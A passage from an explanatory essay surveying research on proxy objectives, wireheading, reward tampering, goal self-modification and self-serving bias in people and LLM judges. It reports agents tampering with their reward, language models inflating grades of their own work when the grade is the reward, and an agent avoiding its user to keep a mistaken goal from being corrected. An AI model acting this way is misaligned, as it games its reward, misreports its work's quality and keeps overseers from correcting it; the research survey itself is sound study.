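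information ≥ D / p

Here p is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one chosen outcome. If v is the threshold and q is slightly above the value that an irrelevant objective achieves, then

D = v log<sub>2</sub>(v/q) + (1 − v) log<sub>2</sub>((1 − v)/(1 − q))

The division by p arises because any one safe outcome will probably be out of reach, so the designer has to identify about 1/p of them. With v = 0.5 and q = 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy needs about 2.3 billion bits.

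That is only about 290 megabytes, which a company could supply. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive figure by assuming that specifying a single safe outcome takes terabytes, and that the agent needs millions or billions of such outcomes. Whether the theorem is alarming therefore depends on quantities nobody has measured. If the proxy uses what a language model has learned about people's wishes from ordinary text, that knowledge would also count towards the requirement.

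The theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other. Human preferences violate this assumption, since someone who learns that a man hates being lied to about his health can guess that he would also hate being lied to about his job. A second theorem allows groups of outcomes that share the same value, and defines p as the chance of reaching a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that p would still be tiny, because similar outcomes tend to be either all reachable or all unreachable. But if a capable agent could reach some group half the time, the minimum would be under 5 bits, using the numbers above.

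Another doubtful assumption is that what people want is unrelated to what the agent can bring about. People have spent centuries building roads, hospitals and courts that make the outcomes they like easier to reach. The theorems also cover only agents that fully maximise an objective set in advance. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that today's systems, which stop training early and then stay fixed, don't explicitly do this.

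Their third theorem, which they call Goldilocks' Law, is more hopeful. However little information the designer supplies, some proxy and some level of optimisation pressure will do better than an agent that knows nothing, provided that the policies such an agent might choose aren't all equally good. Suppose a friend is equally likely to give three replies. A cold one has a proxy score of 0 and a target value of 0, an honest one scores 2 and is worth 2, and a flattering one scores 2.5 but is worth only 0.5. If optimisation multiplies each reply's probability by e<sup>λ × score</sup> and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, the average target value changes as follows:

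| Optimisation pressure λ | Average target value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 1.01 |
| 2 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.61 |

Light pressure helps because it mostly moves her away from cold replies, but heavy pressure leads her to flatter. More generally, a little pressure improves the target whenever the proxy and target are positively correlated under the starting policy. But the improvement may be tiny, and the best λ doesn't follow from the theorem.

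Marklund and colleagues suggest updating the objective as the agent acts, so that the designer doesn't have to anticipate everything. The designer can then correct a bad objective, but only after noticing what the agent is doing.

The survey by Wang and colleagues describes research showing that reinforcement learning can lead models to take more shortcuts, such as relying on hints in the prompt, without a matching rise in how often those shortcuts are disclosed in their written reasoning.

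## Changing one's goals or beliefs so that a goal seems met

Suppose a woman wants 10 units each of money and friendship, and has 4 units of money and 8 of friendship. In the distance-to-goal model, she is 6.32 away from her setpoint, and two more units of money would bring a reward of 1.85. If she instead decides that 5 units of money and 8 of friendship would be enough, her distance falls to 1 and she registers a reward of 5.32, almost three times as much, though nothing in her life has changed. She would get the same reward if she kept her original setpoint and wrongly came to believe that she had 9 units of money and 10 of friendship.

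These numbers are inferred from the formula, not measured in an experiment. Lowering a goal is not always a mistake, since someone who will never earn more may be wise to want less. But the formula gives the same reward whether the new goal is wiser or only easier to meet.

Changing one's goals or beliefs so that a goal seems met is a form of wireheading. *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* (Herd, Read and colleagues, 2018) traces the word to a Larry Niven short story inspired by experiments that electrically stimulated the pleasure centers of animals' brains.

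### Learners that control their own reward

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) gave learning agents a bounded reward for satisfying a need and put them in DoorKey, a small grid world where an agent must fetch a key and open a door. The agents solved the task in 71 of 80 runs when they could not tamper with the reward, but in 2 of 80 when a tampering action was available. In a repeat where each use of that action carried a penalty of 0.01, they solved it in 3 of 20 runs, compared with 20 of 20 when the action was unavailable.

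Language models can do something similar when they grade their own work. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two small models to do a task and then grade their own answers from 0 to 1. When the grade was also the reward, one model's reward for summarising news stories rose to about 0.95, while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. Its accuracy was about 0.20 when the reward came from an outside measure.

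The gap between grade and accuracy was 0.92 for summaries but only about 0.20 for deciding whether a film review was positive. Africa and Ting suggest that models inflate their grades more when the task is ambiguous, which would be a problem for ambiguous goals like friendship. Part of the gap may come from the accuracy measure, which compares a summary with a reference text and can give a good summary a low score. Even when the grades had no effect on the reward, the gap for summaries was about 0.55. The difference between the gaps with and without that effect is therefore better evidence of wireheading than the 0.92 gap itself.

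### Four ways a goal can change

Herd and colleagues classify changes by what changes and whether the agent intends it:

| | Happens through learning | Agent does it deliberately |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent wants | Motivation drift | Motivation hacking |
| How the agent represents the world | Representation drift | Representation hacking |

People's motivations drift because anything that predicts reward can become rewarding. Herd and colleagues point out that people collect stamps while their neighbors go hungry. A designer could prevent this drift in a machine by hand-coding its goals and making it work out every time whether a plan leads to them, so that intermediate steps never acquire value of their own.

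But even if an agent's goal is fixed, its understanding of that goal changes as it learns. An agent built to make people happy might treat them kindly at first and later conclude that forcing heroin on them works better. People have some protection against this, because their values can outlive the beliefs that first supported them. A Christian who loses faith may go on helping the poor because helping has become worthwhile in itself. Preventing motivation drift removes this protection and so makes representation drift more dangerous.

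Letting value spread, however, leaves the agent open to hacking. Herd and colleagues imagine a device that keeps its owner ecstatic, switching off only long enough for them to eat and stay safe. Someone who adds up future rewards would accept the device, while someone who asks whether their present goals would still be achieved would refuse it.

An agent can ask that question only if it predicts the outcome of each plan in detail, which takes far more computation than relying on learned associations. People probably make such predictions for only some of their decisions. They have also learned that new pleasures tend to be good, so the idea of a new pleasure can attract them before they have tried it. As a compromise, Herd and colleagues suggest that an AI could choose its thoughts by association but evaluate its actions in full.

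Even this doesn't prevent representation hacking. An agent that values rabbits might simulate them instead of looking after real ones, and if value spreads between similar things, the simulated rabbits will gain some of that value. The designer could define the goal so that no simulation counts, but the agent would then rely even more on a handwritten definition, which representation drift can undermine. Herd and colleagues don't resolve the dilemma that humanlike motivation resists representation drift but risks the other three changes, while fixed goals mostly avoid those three but are vulnerable to drift.

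### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies an extreme form of representation hacking. It places a *delusion box* between an agent and the world. The box initially passes every observation through unchanged, but the agent can program it to show anything.

An agent that seeks reward will program the box to show the maximum reward of 1. Let P be the probability it gives to the box existing, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using it. Trying the box is worth at least P. Not trying it is worth at most Pr̄ + (1 − P), even if a world without the box would pay the maximum. The agent will therefore use the box once

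P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

The agent has to be 67% sure that the box exists if honest work yields 0.5, and 91% sure if honest work yields 0.9. Exploring the world can make the agent as sure as it needs to be.

An agent with a goal is no safer if it judges success by its observations. Suppose it halves the value of success for every step of delay. It could get the right observations in ten steps by achieving the goal, or fake them in three using a box that may not exist. It will use the box if it thinks the chance that the box exists is above 1 in 128. An agent that tries to predict its observations will use the box to make them constant. Only an agent that seeks knowledge has a reason to leave the box alone, because it can't learn about the outside world from observations it has faked.

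Ring and Orseau offer these results as arguments, not full proofs. They also consider a simplified case in which the environment can rewrite the reward-seeking agent's code. The agent's reward is already at the maximum, so it only has to keep its code intact, and it behaves like an agent whose only goal is survival.

### Judging a plan by present goals

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) replies that an agent need not judge its success by what it observes. He gives the example of his dogs, which he can't see or hear. He is content because he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and observations matter to him because they keep that belief accurate. A film of happy dogs wouldn't help, because he knows it doesn't show the real kitchen.

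His toy agent earns a point whenever it guesses the position of a hidden switch. Two visible switches give it clues, and a delusion box can replace its view of them. The switches follow a pattern that has a 1% chance of breaking at each step. After 50 steps with the box on, the chance that the pattern has run undisturbed is 0.99<sup>50</sup> ≈ 61%, so the agent's guesses would get worse. The agent leaves the box off because it needs to see the real switches to guess well.

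The same reasoning applies to changing a goal. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, imagine a chess program that finds a bug that lets it rewrite its own goal, so that every position counts as perfect. Suppose it now earns 0.6 per move on average, but would play carelessly after the change and earn only 0.1 by its original standard. With γ = 0.9, a steady reward is worth ten times its value per move. Whether the program makes the change depends on how it judges the future:

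| How the program judges the future | Value of changing the goal | Value of playing on | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the goal it will have then | 10 | 6 | Changes it |
| By its present goal, assuming that it will play as well as before | 6 | 6 | Indifferent |
| By its present goal, allowing for its careless play | 1 | 6 | Refuses |

Everitt, Filan and colleagues prove that a program of the last kind will make only harmless changes to itself if it plans perfectly. By the same test, the woman gains nothing from lowering her setpoint. She is still 6.32 away from (10, 10), and she will probably try less hard. Hibbard gives the same reason for not becoming a methamphetamine addict in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013). He cares about his health and his wife now, and he foresees that as an addict he would stop caring about them.

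### What the refusal depends on

An agent that protects its current goal will do so even if the goal is wrong. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues describe an agent that should collect diamonds but whose reward setting mistakenly favors rocks. If it walks past its user, the user corrects the setting. An ordinary reward-seeking agent changes the settings so that both rocks and diamonds earn reward. An agent that judges outcomes by its current reward setting, and foresees how a correction would change its later choices, avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks.

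One fix is to have the agent plan as though it will always have its present reward. It then has no reason to avoid the user, so it accepts the correction and collects diamonds. But it also has no reason to protect its goal from accidental changes. People seem relaxed about some changes in what they value, such as their taste in ice cream, but horrified at the thought of others, such as ceasing to love their children.

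Basing reward on the agent's beliefs is also difficult because the reward function has to interpret those beliefs correctly. Suppose (0.9, 0.1) means that the agent is 90% sure the man is well. If further learning reverses the order of the two numbers, a reward function that still reads them in the old order will reward the opposite belief. An agent might also find beliefs that its reward function misinterprets as success. Hibbard's argument also rests on examples, and it requires the designer's description of the goal to match something in the agent's learned model, which is easier for "the hidden switch" than for "a good friend".

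An agent that is still learning its goal can also arrange its evidence so that it infers an easier one, as Everitt and Hutter's chess program did by jamming its sensor. A friend who isn't sure how much she owes the man could ask only people who will tell her she has done enough, and then sincerely pursue the goal she infers from their answers.

### Desires that something else edits

In all these arguments, the agent considers a change to its goal as a plan and decides whether to carry it out. Steven Byrnes, in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, describes agents in which one part plans how to satisfy the agent's current desires, which may not include reward. Most changes to those desires come from another part, which Byrnes likens to a simple-minded demon. It checks the desires against the reward signal and edits them when the two disagree.

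A desire for reward itself could arise if the planner was thinking about its reward signal when an unexpected reward arrived. Byrnes gives two reasons why this might not happen often. First, if the editing process gives credit to whatever came just before the surprise, the reward signal arrives slightly too late to get it. Second, if an existing desire already predicts a reward, ideas learned later gain no value from that reward. For example, a child learns that sweets are rewarding and later learns that sweets cause certain signals in the brain. The sweets already predict the reward correctly, so the prediction error is zero and the brain signals acquire no value.

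Byrnes therefore expects people to want a higher reward, other things being equal, but not to want it above everything else. He isn't sure whether a robot would try to seize a remote control that delivered its rewards. A planner that understood the editing process might also sabotage it to keep its current desires, which would make the agent harder to correct.

Because of this division, a sensible refusal to lower one's standards can't always keep them from falling. The woman might never agree to lower her standards for friendship, but they could still fall a little each time she feels pleased after a short, easy visit, because this happens without a plan she could reject.

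In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) try to close this gap by having the agent decide whether to learn from an experience. When a reward differs from what the agent expected, their method trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with the new experience and one without. The agent then uses its current estimates to score how each copy would behave. It discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score.

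In one test, an agent is supposed to move a box upwards, but a faulty cell gives a bonus of 5, and the best way to keep collecting it involves moving the box down. Ordinary learners exploited the fault, but the method avoided doing so. Across four grid worlds and three simulated robots, it did about as well as an agent trained on the true reward.

Opryshko and colleagues first trained the agents on experience free of hacking, because otherwise the method's estimates couldn't be used to tell real progress from a trick. One of their grid worlds contains a bucket that makes every cell look like a watered tomato, much like a delusion box. There they gave the method an undeluded model of the world for scoring the two copies. They also prove that if the estimates can be wrong by up to ε, the method may accept a change that lowers true performance by as much as 2ε.

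### Why imagining freedom isn't enough

In *Human preferences as RL critic values*, Herd distinguishes daydreaming about freedom from planning to get it. The prediction-error formula shows how a critic could learn this distinction.

Suppose a daydream about freedom starts with a value of 5 and ordinary life has a value of 0. Starting to daydream produces an error of 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5. Ending the daydream produces an error of 0 − 5 = −5, which counts as −4.5 after one step of discounting, so the initial pleasure and later disappointment cancel exactly. If ordinary life stays at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1, the daydream's value falls to 4.5 after one daydream and below 1 after sixteen. A plan that does lead to freedom keeps its value. An agent that judges plans by its model of the world can reject the daydream sooner, because it predicts that daydreaming will leave it no freer.

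The daydream's value settles at 0 only if the thought brings no reward of its own. If imagined approval brings a faint reward of 0.5, in line with Byrnes's theory, the value settles at 0.5, and the woman can go on enjoying the man's imaginary gratitude without helping him.

### Choosing goals by expected surprise

Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, uses the way prediction errors cancel to propose how agents choose their goals. A *subjective function* scores possible goals using the agent's own internal state. Gershman sets out five criteria for a good one:

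- It should lead the agent to many different goals, not round and round a few.
- It should favor goals within reach and let the agent move on once it achieves them.
- It should reuse calculations that the agent already makes.
- It should be hard to game by self-deception.
- It shouldn't depend on how a designer describes the agent's situation, such as whether hunger counts as part of it.

Gershman's candidate is the discounted sum of the prediction errors that the agent can expect while pursuing a goal. If the critic's estimates stay fixed in the meantime, each intermediate estimate enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves

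U = V − V̂

Here V is the true value of pursuing the goal, meaning the average reward it will bring, and V̂ is the critic's estimate. A goal worth 5 that the critic estimates at 3 has a U of 2. Once the critic has learned the goal's true value, U is 0 and the agent looks for something new. This is one explanation of where goals come from, but it doesn't favor worthwhile goals over pointless ones. Gershman's examples include a man who set a record by visiting 46,495 pubs.

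Gershman argues that U is resistant to self-deception. Suppose an agent with V = V̂ = 5 makes every state rewarding, so that V rises to 10. Once the critic learns the new value, V̂ is also 10 and U returns to 0. But until then, U can be as high as 5. The agent can also raise U by lowering its estimate of its prospects. If V̂ falls from 5 to 2 while V stays at 5, U rises from 0 to 3, although nothing has improved.

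Gershman replies that inflating errors, for example by learning more slowly, makes the agent perform worse and so lowers V. That is plausible, but V would have to fall as far as V̂. If V fell only to 4, U would still be 2.

Gershman also proposes a mixture, αV + (1 − α)U, because an agent that already knows the value of everything should still prefer what is better. He suggests that people differ in α and therefore in how easily they deceive themselves. The table applies the mixture to the same example, assuming that low estimates reduce V to 4 and that the critic has learned to predict rewards accurately in the world where everything is rewarding.

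| α | Accurate estimates | Low estimates | Everything rewarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 3.6 | 8 |

A high α removes the benefit of low estimates but creates a benefit from finding everything rewarding. With these numbers, no value of α removes both benefits. Gershman observes that a creature that enjoyed falling off cliffs wouldn't live long. That limit on self-deception comes from natural selection, not from U.

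An agent that overestimates its prospects can expect to be disappointed. If V̂ is 7 and V is 5, U is −2. Delay makes the disappointment count for less, so with γ = 0.9, a disappointment of 2 counts as only 0.70 if it comes ten steps later. Gershman therefore predicts that optimistic agents will avoid information and pessimistic ones will seek it, and cites experiments in which people avoid unwelcome news about themselves. This supports U as a theory of human behavior, but it is also a reason to doubt that U would work as a safeguard. A woman who overestimates how well her friend is doing, for example, has a reason to put off asking him, even though asking would show her that she was wrong.

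## Self-serving judgement in people and language models

A person can feel that things are going well by weighing accurate information in her own favor, without lowering a goal or faking an observation. Economists have measured this *self-serving bias* by giving both sides of a dispute the same facts. Language models that judge their own work often seem to favor it too, but part of this apparent bias comes from poor judging.

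### One case, two sides

*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a series of experiments in which pairs of people argued over a road accident. One person played a motorcyclist suing for $100,000, and the other the driver. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, and each knew the other had them too. Each then guessed how much a judge who had read this material had awarded, with a reward for a close guess. The judge had awarded $30,560. On average, the motorcyclists' guesses were almost twice as high as the drivers'.

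The pair then had 30 minutes to agree on a payment. Each side made a sealed offer every five minutes, and every failed round cost each side $5,000 in legal fees. The experimenters converted these fees into small sums of real money or points towards a grade. If the pair never agreed, the judge's award set the payment, and each side lost $25,000 in fees.

Under these rules, people who disagree about how the judge will rule can quickly run out of time to settle. Settling at the start saves the two sides $50,000 in combined fees. If their guesses differ by less than that, some payment will look better to both than the judge's ruling. Each failed round reduces the saving by $10,000. In a later experiment, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, found that pairs who never settled had guesses $41,800 apart on average, compared with about $6,600 for pairs who did.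 If both sides trust their guesses, a pair that is $41,800 apart has only one round in which to agree, because after that settling saves only $40,000 and no payment will satisfy both.

*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) showed that self-serving bias itself causes failed negotiations. To rule out the possibility that stubborn people both guess high and bargain hard, the experiment varied when people learned their roles. Some knew their side before they read the case. Others read it, guessed the award and said what a fair settlement would be, and learned their side only just before negotiating. Autor (2006), in the lecture notes *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, points out that the timing no longer seemed to matter once the analysis allowed for the difference between the two sides' perceptions. The bias therefore seems to arise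 mainly while people read the case already knowing which arguments they would like to be strong.

Similar biases appear when people decide what is fair. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff describe a study in which one person worked seven hours and earned $25, and another worked ten hours. People in the role of the ten-hour worker thought they deserved $35.24 on average, while people in the other role thought the ten-hour worker deserved $30.29. The ten-hour worker would receive $35.71 under equal hourly pay and $25 under equal total pay, so each group could defend its answer with a reasonable principle. Goals such as justice leave a lot of room for this bias because people can choose among several plausible standards.

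In the bargaining experiments in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992), larger biases about what was fair strongly predicted longer strikes. Babcock and Loewenstein also report evidence of the bias from real negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania.

### Looking for weaknesses

*Creating Convergence* tested a remedy on 98 business students. In half of the pairs, each side had to list the weaknesses in its own case before guessing the award. Of the pairs that made no list, 35% failed to settle, compared with 4% of those that did. The average gap between the two sides' guesses was about $21,800 without the list and $4,700 with it.

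People also read in the instructions that judges' rulings are often worse than each side expects, and this alone might have changed their guesses. But in an earlier experiment, telling people about the bias had no effect on the bias or on settlements. Those who were told expected the other side to be biased but thought they were immune themselves. So it seems more likely that writing the list made the difference.

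Experience may not correct the bias either. A lawyer whose cases keep turning out worse than he expected can blame unfair judges. The woman who wants to be a good friend would probably learn more by writing down reasons her last visit might not have helped than by reminding herself that people are biased.

### Good and bad news about oneself

Eil and Rao (2011), in *The Good News-Bad News Effect*, gave people objective information about their own intelligence and beauty. People who got good news changed their beliefs roughly as Bayes' rule requires. Those who got bad news gave too little weight to the strength of the evidence, responded much less predictably, and became averse to learning more. When the information was about something neutral, people responded to good and bad news in the same way.

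A small imbalance can add up. Suppose the woman starts with even odds that she is a good listener, and hears five favorable comments and five equally strong unfavorable ones. If each favorable comment triples the odds and each unfavorable one divides them by three, she ends where she began. If she lets each unfavorable comment divide the odds by only 1.5, she ends at 32 to 1 in her own favor, although she hasn't ignored a single comment. (The people in the experiment responded to bad news more erratically than this.)

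People can also avoid hearing bad news. *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information* (Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2021) explains this by "motivated attention", a desire to get information that is pleasant to think about and to avoid information that isn't. Gershman's model of goal choice likewise predicts that optimists will avoid information. Avoidance can do more lasting damage than weighing the evidence badly. If the woman never asks the man how he is, she has no complaint to reconsider later, as she would if she had heard one and discounted it.

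### Why people deceive themselves

The psychologist William von Hippel and the biologist Robert Trivers proposed that self-deception evolved because it helps people deceive others. A liar has to keep track of both the truth and the lie, and may look nervous. Someone who believes their own exaggeration has neither problem, and other people forgive an honest mistake more readily than a lie. On this theory, the motorcyclist overestimates the strength of the case because a sincere advocate is more persuasive.

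Steven Byrnes rejects this theory and thinks ordinary motivated reasoning is enough to explain the bias. In his view, the brain tends to keep thoughts that feel good and drop those that feel bad. This helps with planning, because it keeps a person's attention on promising plans and away from terrible ones. But the same process leads people away from unwelcome evidence, because thinking about it feels bad too. The bias would then be a by-product of letting value steer attention, so it wouldn't need a separate purpose to explain it.

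Byrnes also doubts that genes could make people misunderstand one particular subject, such as the purpose of laughter, because the brain learns its concepts from experience. He compares this to asking a programmer to edit the training code of an image classifier so that it is confused only about the tires of one model of car. This is a good objection to the idea that evolution keeps people from understanding specific facts, but a weaker objection to the idea that people evolved a general tendency to think well of themselves, which is all that von Hippel and Trivers need for their argument.

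The bargaining experiments fit Byrnes's explanation well. People had the weaknesses of their case in front of them, and most of the bias disappeared when they had to think about those weaknesses. They also had a reason to guess accurately, and their bias led to costly delays. But they knew they were about to negotiate, so they may have been preparing to persuade someone. Both theories could be partly right, since the habit might have begun as a by-product of attention and survived because it made people more convincing.

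### Is the model biased or just wrong?

An AI judge's *self-preference* is its tendency to rate its own output above equally good output by others. How often a judge picks its own answers is a poor measure of this, because those answers may be better. A strong model judging its answers against a much weaker model's may be right to pick its own every time.

Researchers have tried to solve this by looking only at cases where the judge's own answer was worse. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that even these cases can mislead, because a model that got a question wrong may not understand it, and so may also vote for wrong answers it didn't write.

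Their solution is the *evaluator quality baseline*. The judge first compares its own wrong answer with a correct one, then compares another model's wrong answer with the same correct one:

self-preference = P(vote for its own wrong answer) − P(vote for another model's wrong answer)

For tasks with no correct answer, such as summarising news, they use answers that other AI models rated as worse. The table shows results for five Qwen2.5 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. The middle column follows from the other two.

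| Size of judge (parameters) | Votes for its own wrong answer | Votes for others' wrong answers | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 53.9% | 51.1% | 2.8 points |
| 7 billion | 52.8% | 42.5% | 10.3 points |
| 14 billion | 60.0% | 47.1% | 12.9 points |
| 32 billion | 67.6% | 50.5% | 17.1 points |
| 72 billion | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 points |

The smallest model voted for its own wrong answers more than half the time, but it was almost as generous to everyone else's.

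Roytburg and colleagues applied the baseline to 37,448 comparisons from replications of four earlier studies, covering 16 models and nine sets of questions. On average, 89.6% of the apparent self-preference also appeared when the judge rated another model's equally wrong answer, leaving 10.4% specific to the judge's own answers. About half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant.

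The judges in this average differ widely. When GPT-4 judged news summaries from one collection, it was about 18 points less likely to vote for its own worse summary than for another model's. On MMLU, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model favored its own wrong answers by 23 points. The models are also old by now, and the remaining bias in the table grows with the size of the judge, so more than a tenth of the apparent bias may be real in newer, stronger models.

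Two wrong answers may not be equally bad, which could distort the comparison. Roytburg and colleagues checked for this by using only cases where the other model made the same mistake as the judge, and got similar results.

### One answer, eight judges

Roytburg and colleagues vary the author while keeping the judge fixed, whereas Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, compare how different judges rank the same answer. They had eight recent models answer 620 questions that doctors had asked during their work. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question from best to worst without being told who wrote them. They measured bias as the average rank an answer got from the other seven judges minus the rank its own author gave it.

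All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. The table shows four of the models, with two columns of ranks calculated from how often each judge placed its own answer above a competitor's and from that judge's measured bias.

| Judge | Own answer beats a competitor's | Average rank from itself | Average rank from other judges | Bias |
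|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.9 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30.2% | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.7 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.3 |

Claude Opus 5 voted for itself most often, but the other judges also ranked its answers best. GPT-5.6 Sol had a much larger bias, because the other judges ranked its answers near the middle.

Poor judging might explain the Qwen models' results. A judge that ranked the answers at random would give its own an average rank of 4.5, which is 2.5 places better than the rank the other judges gave Qwen 3.8 27B. But random errors would make a judge rank the best answers too low, so they can't explain why Claude Opus 5 favored itself. They also can't explain the result for GPT-5.6 Sol, since a random ranking would have left its answers near the middle.

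The bias was about the same, at 1.26 places, when the judges ranked a sample of answers without a list of criteria. It was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places, when they ranked simulated conversations with patients. Judges from the same family as the author, including the author itself, ranked an answer 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. If only the author were biased, averaging its ranks with those of a related model should have roughly halved the effect. A company probably can't avoid this bias by choosing a different model from the same family as the judge.

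These figures show that judges disagree with one another about their own answers, but they don't show who is right. If a model treats a certain drug as the best first treatment, it will recommend the drug and then, as a judge, rank that recommendation highly, even if it doesn't recognise the answer as its own. It may also be right about the drug. Ansari and colleagues have not completed the review of the answers by doctors, so the other judges' average is the only standard so far.

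### Telling the judge who wrote it

A model judging its own writing might recognise the style, or simply like it. To remove the effect of writing style, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models choose ingredients for a story instead of writing one. Each model picked 20 items from a list of 200 one-sentence descriptions of events, characters, settings and styles, and did this 30 times. The models' selections differed enough for a simple program to identify the right model about half the time. All ten models then scored every selection from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence.

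Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. This advantage disappeared once the analysis accounted for how good each model's selections were and how strict each judge was. That analysis excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same scores, but a second analysis that included all ten and allowed their biases to differ also found no significant self-preference.

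Chae and colleagues then told each judge, sometimes falsely, that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score by 0.43 points compared with labelling it as another model's, while the true author made no significant difference. Compared with their earlier scores without labels, six judges raised the scores of selections labelled as their own and lowered those of selections labelled as another's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro clearly did only the first, and GPT-5.5 clearly did only the second.

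A smaller test on research proposals had mixed results. Labelling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by about 0.2 on a ten-point scale and its novelty score by about 0.24, but lowered its feasibility score by about 0.12.

In the medical study, by contrast, showing the judges which model wrote each answer slightly reduced the average bias, from 1.24 places to 1.15. This may be because a product name is a weaker cue than the words "your own", since a model may not know which product it is. The tasks also differed, with the medical judges ranking eight answers side by side and the story judges scoring one selection at a time. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that models judged code more leniently just after writing it than when they saw the same code in a new conversation, but telling them outright that they had written it had little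 effect.

Hiding the author's name is still sensible when a label might affect the scores, but it can't remove a preference that comes from the answer itself. Most of the bias the medical study found occurred when the names were hidden.

### Reducing self-preference

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, measured self-preference bias in 20 models using pairs of answers of roughly equal quality. Two other models scored every answer out of ten, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and a choice counted only if it was the same both times.

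LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of such pairs. When two other models had written the answers, it chose a given answer 43.4% of the time, so its self-preference was 30.7 percentage points. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 19.3% and 42.2%, so it favored other models by about 23 points. Of the 20 models, eight favored themselves, nine favored others and three had almost no bias. A judge could be good at telling clearly better answers from worse ones and still be biased.

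Subtracting the second figure can leave some of the effect of general style preferences, which Yang, Hu and colleagues say it removes. The figure is an average over other models' answers, so it doesn't correct for a preference that the judge's own answers satisfy more often. A judge that gives higher scores to bulleted lists, and uses them more than other models do, would still seem to favor its own answers.

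To reduce the bias, they had the judge compare each pair of answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer that won on most of these won overall. This was meant to stop one attractive feature from influencing the judge's opinion of everything else. Across four models with a strong self-preference, the method reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. The reduction was 69.9% for LongCat-Flash-Chat, so the average for the other three was less than 20%. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning first was less reliable and sometimes made the bias slightly worse. Roytburg and colleagues also got mixed results from asking for reasoning.

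The separate comparisons require no retraining, but they leave much of the bias in place.

### Where people and models are alike

People and language models share at least one cause of bias, which is that they judge their own work by the same beliefs that guided it. Someone who thinks that good friends are blunt will be blunt with a friend and then think she has been a good friend. A model that wrongly believes a drug is the best treatment will recommend it and then approve of the recommendation. This can happen without vanity, and trying harder to be fair won't fix it, because the person or model would apply the same mistaken belief again. A judge who doesn't share the belief is more likely to notice the mistake.

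A stake in the result can also bias both people and models. The motorcyclist wants a large award, and the woman would like to think that she helped. A model ranking anonymous medical answers gains nothing at the time by putting its own first. But when Africa and Ting rewarded models according to the grades they gave their own work, the models learned to grade their own poor summaries highly. As with people, a favorable judgement brought a reward whether or not it was accurate. Separating the grade from the reward removes this incentive, but it doesn't correct mistaken beliefs.

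Labels clearly affect models' judgements in a way that resembles self-serving bias in people, but the cause is unclear. People who happened to play the motorcyclist saw a stronger case for the motorcyclist, and models scored a selection higher when it was labelled as theirs. The models may have picked this up from human writing, where people often defend their own work, but none of these studies tested that. The remedies also look similar, since people became less biased when they listed weaknesses and some models did when they considered one criterion at a time. Yang, Hu and colleagues took the second idea from research on the limits of human working memory, but they present this only as an analogy.

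Much of the bias that Roytburg and colleagues examined resembles human bias only in its result. A model judge that can't tell right answers from wrong ones will sometimes vote for its own wrong answer, just as it votes for other models' wrong answers. The motorcyclists and drivers instead tended to err in opposite directions, depending on which side they were on. A more capable judge would mistake wrong answers for right ones less often, but even experienced negotiators still make errors that depend on their side.

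Avoiding bad news has no close equivalent in these tests of AI judges, because the researchers decide what each judge sees. An agent that ran its own experiments could stop as soon as a result looked good, and could end up as poorly informed as a person who is afraid to ask.

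## Calibration and checks against a few known outcomes

A company that suspects its AI judge of bias can compare the judge's scores with trusted labels, which are assessments accurate enough to count as the truth. Trusted labels are expensive, so the company will have them for only a few cases. These can correct an average quite well, but they are much less useful for predicting what will happen once a model starts training on the judge's scores.

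### What calibration measures

If a judge gives each of 100 essays an 80% chance of being good and only 60 of them are, the judge is overconfident. A *calibrated* judge's stated probabilities match the results, so 80% of the essays it gives an 80% chance are good, and 30% of those it gives a 30% chance.

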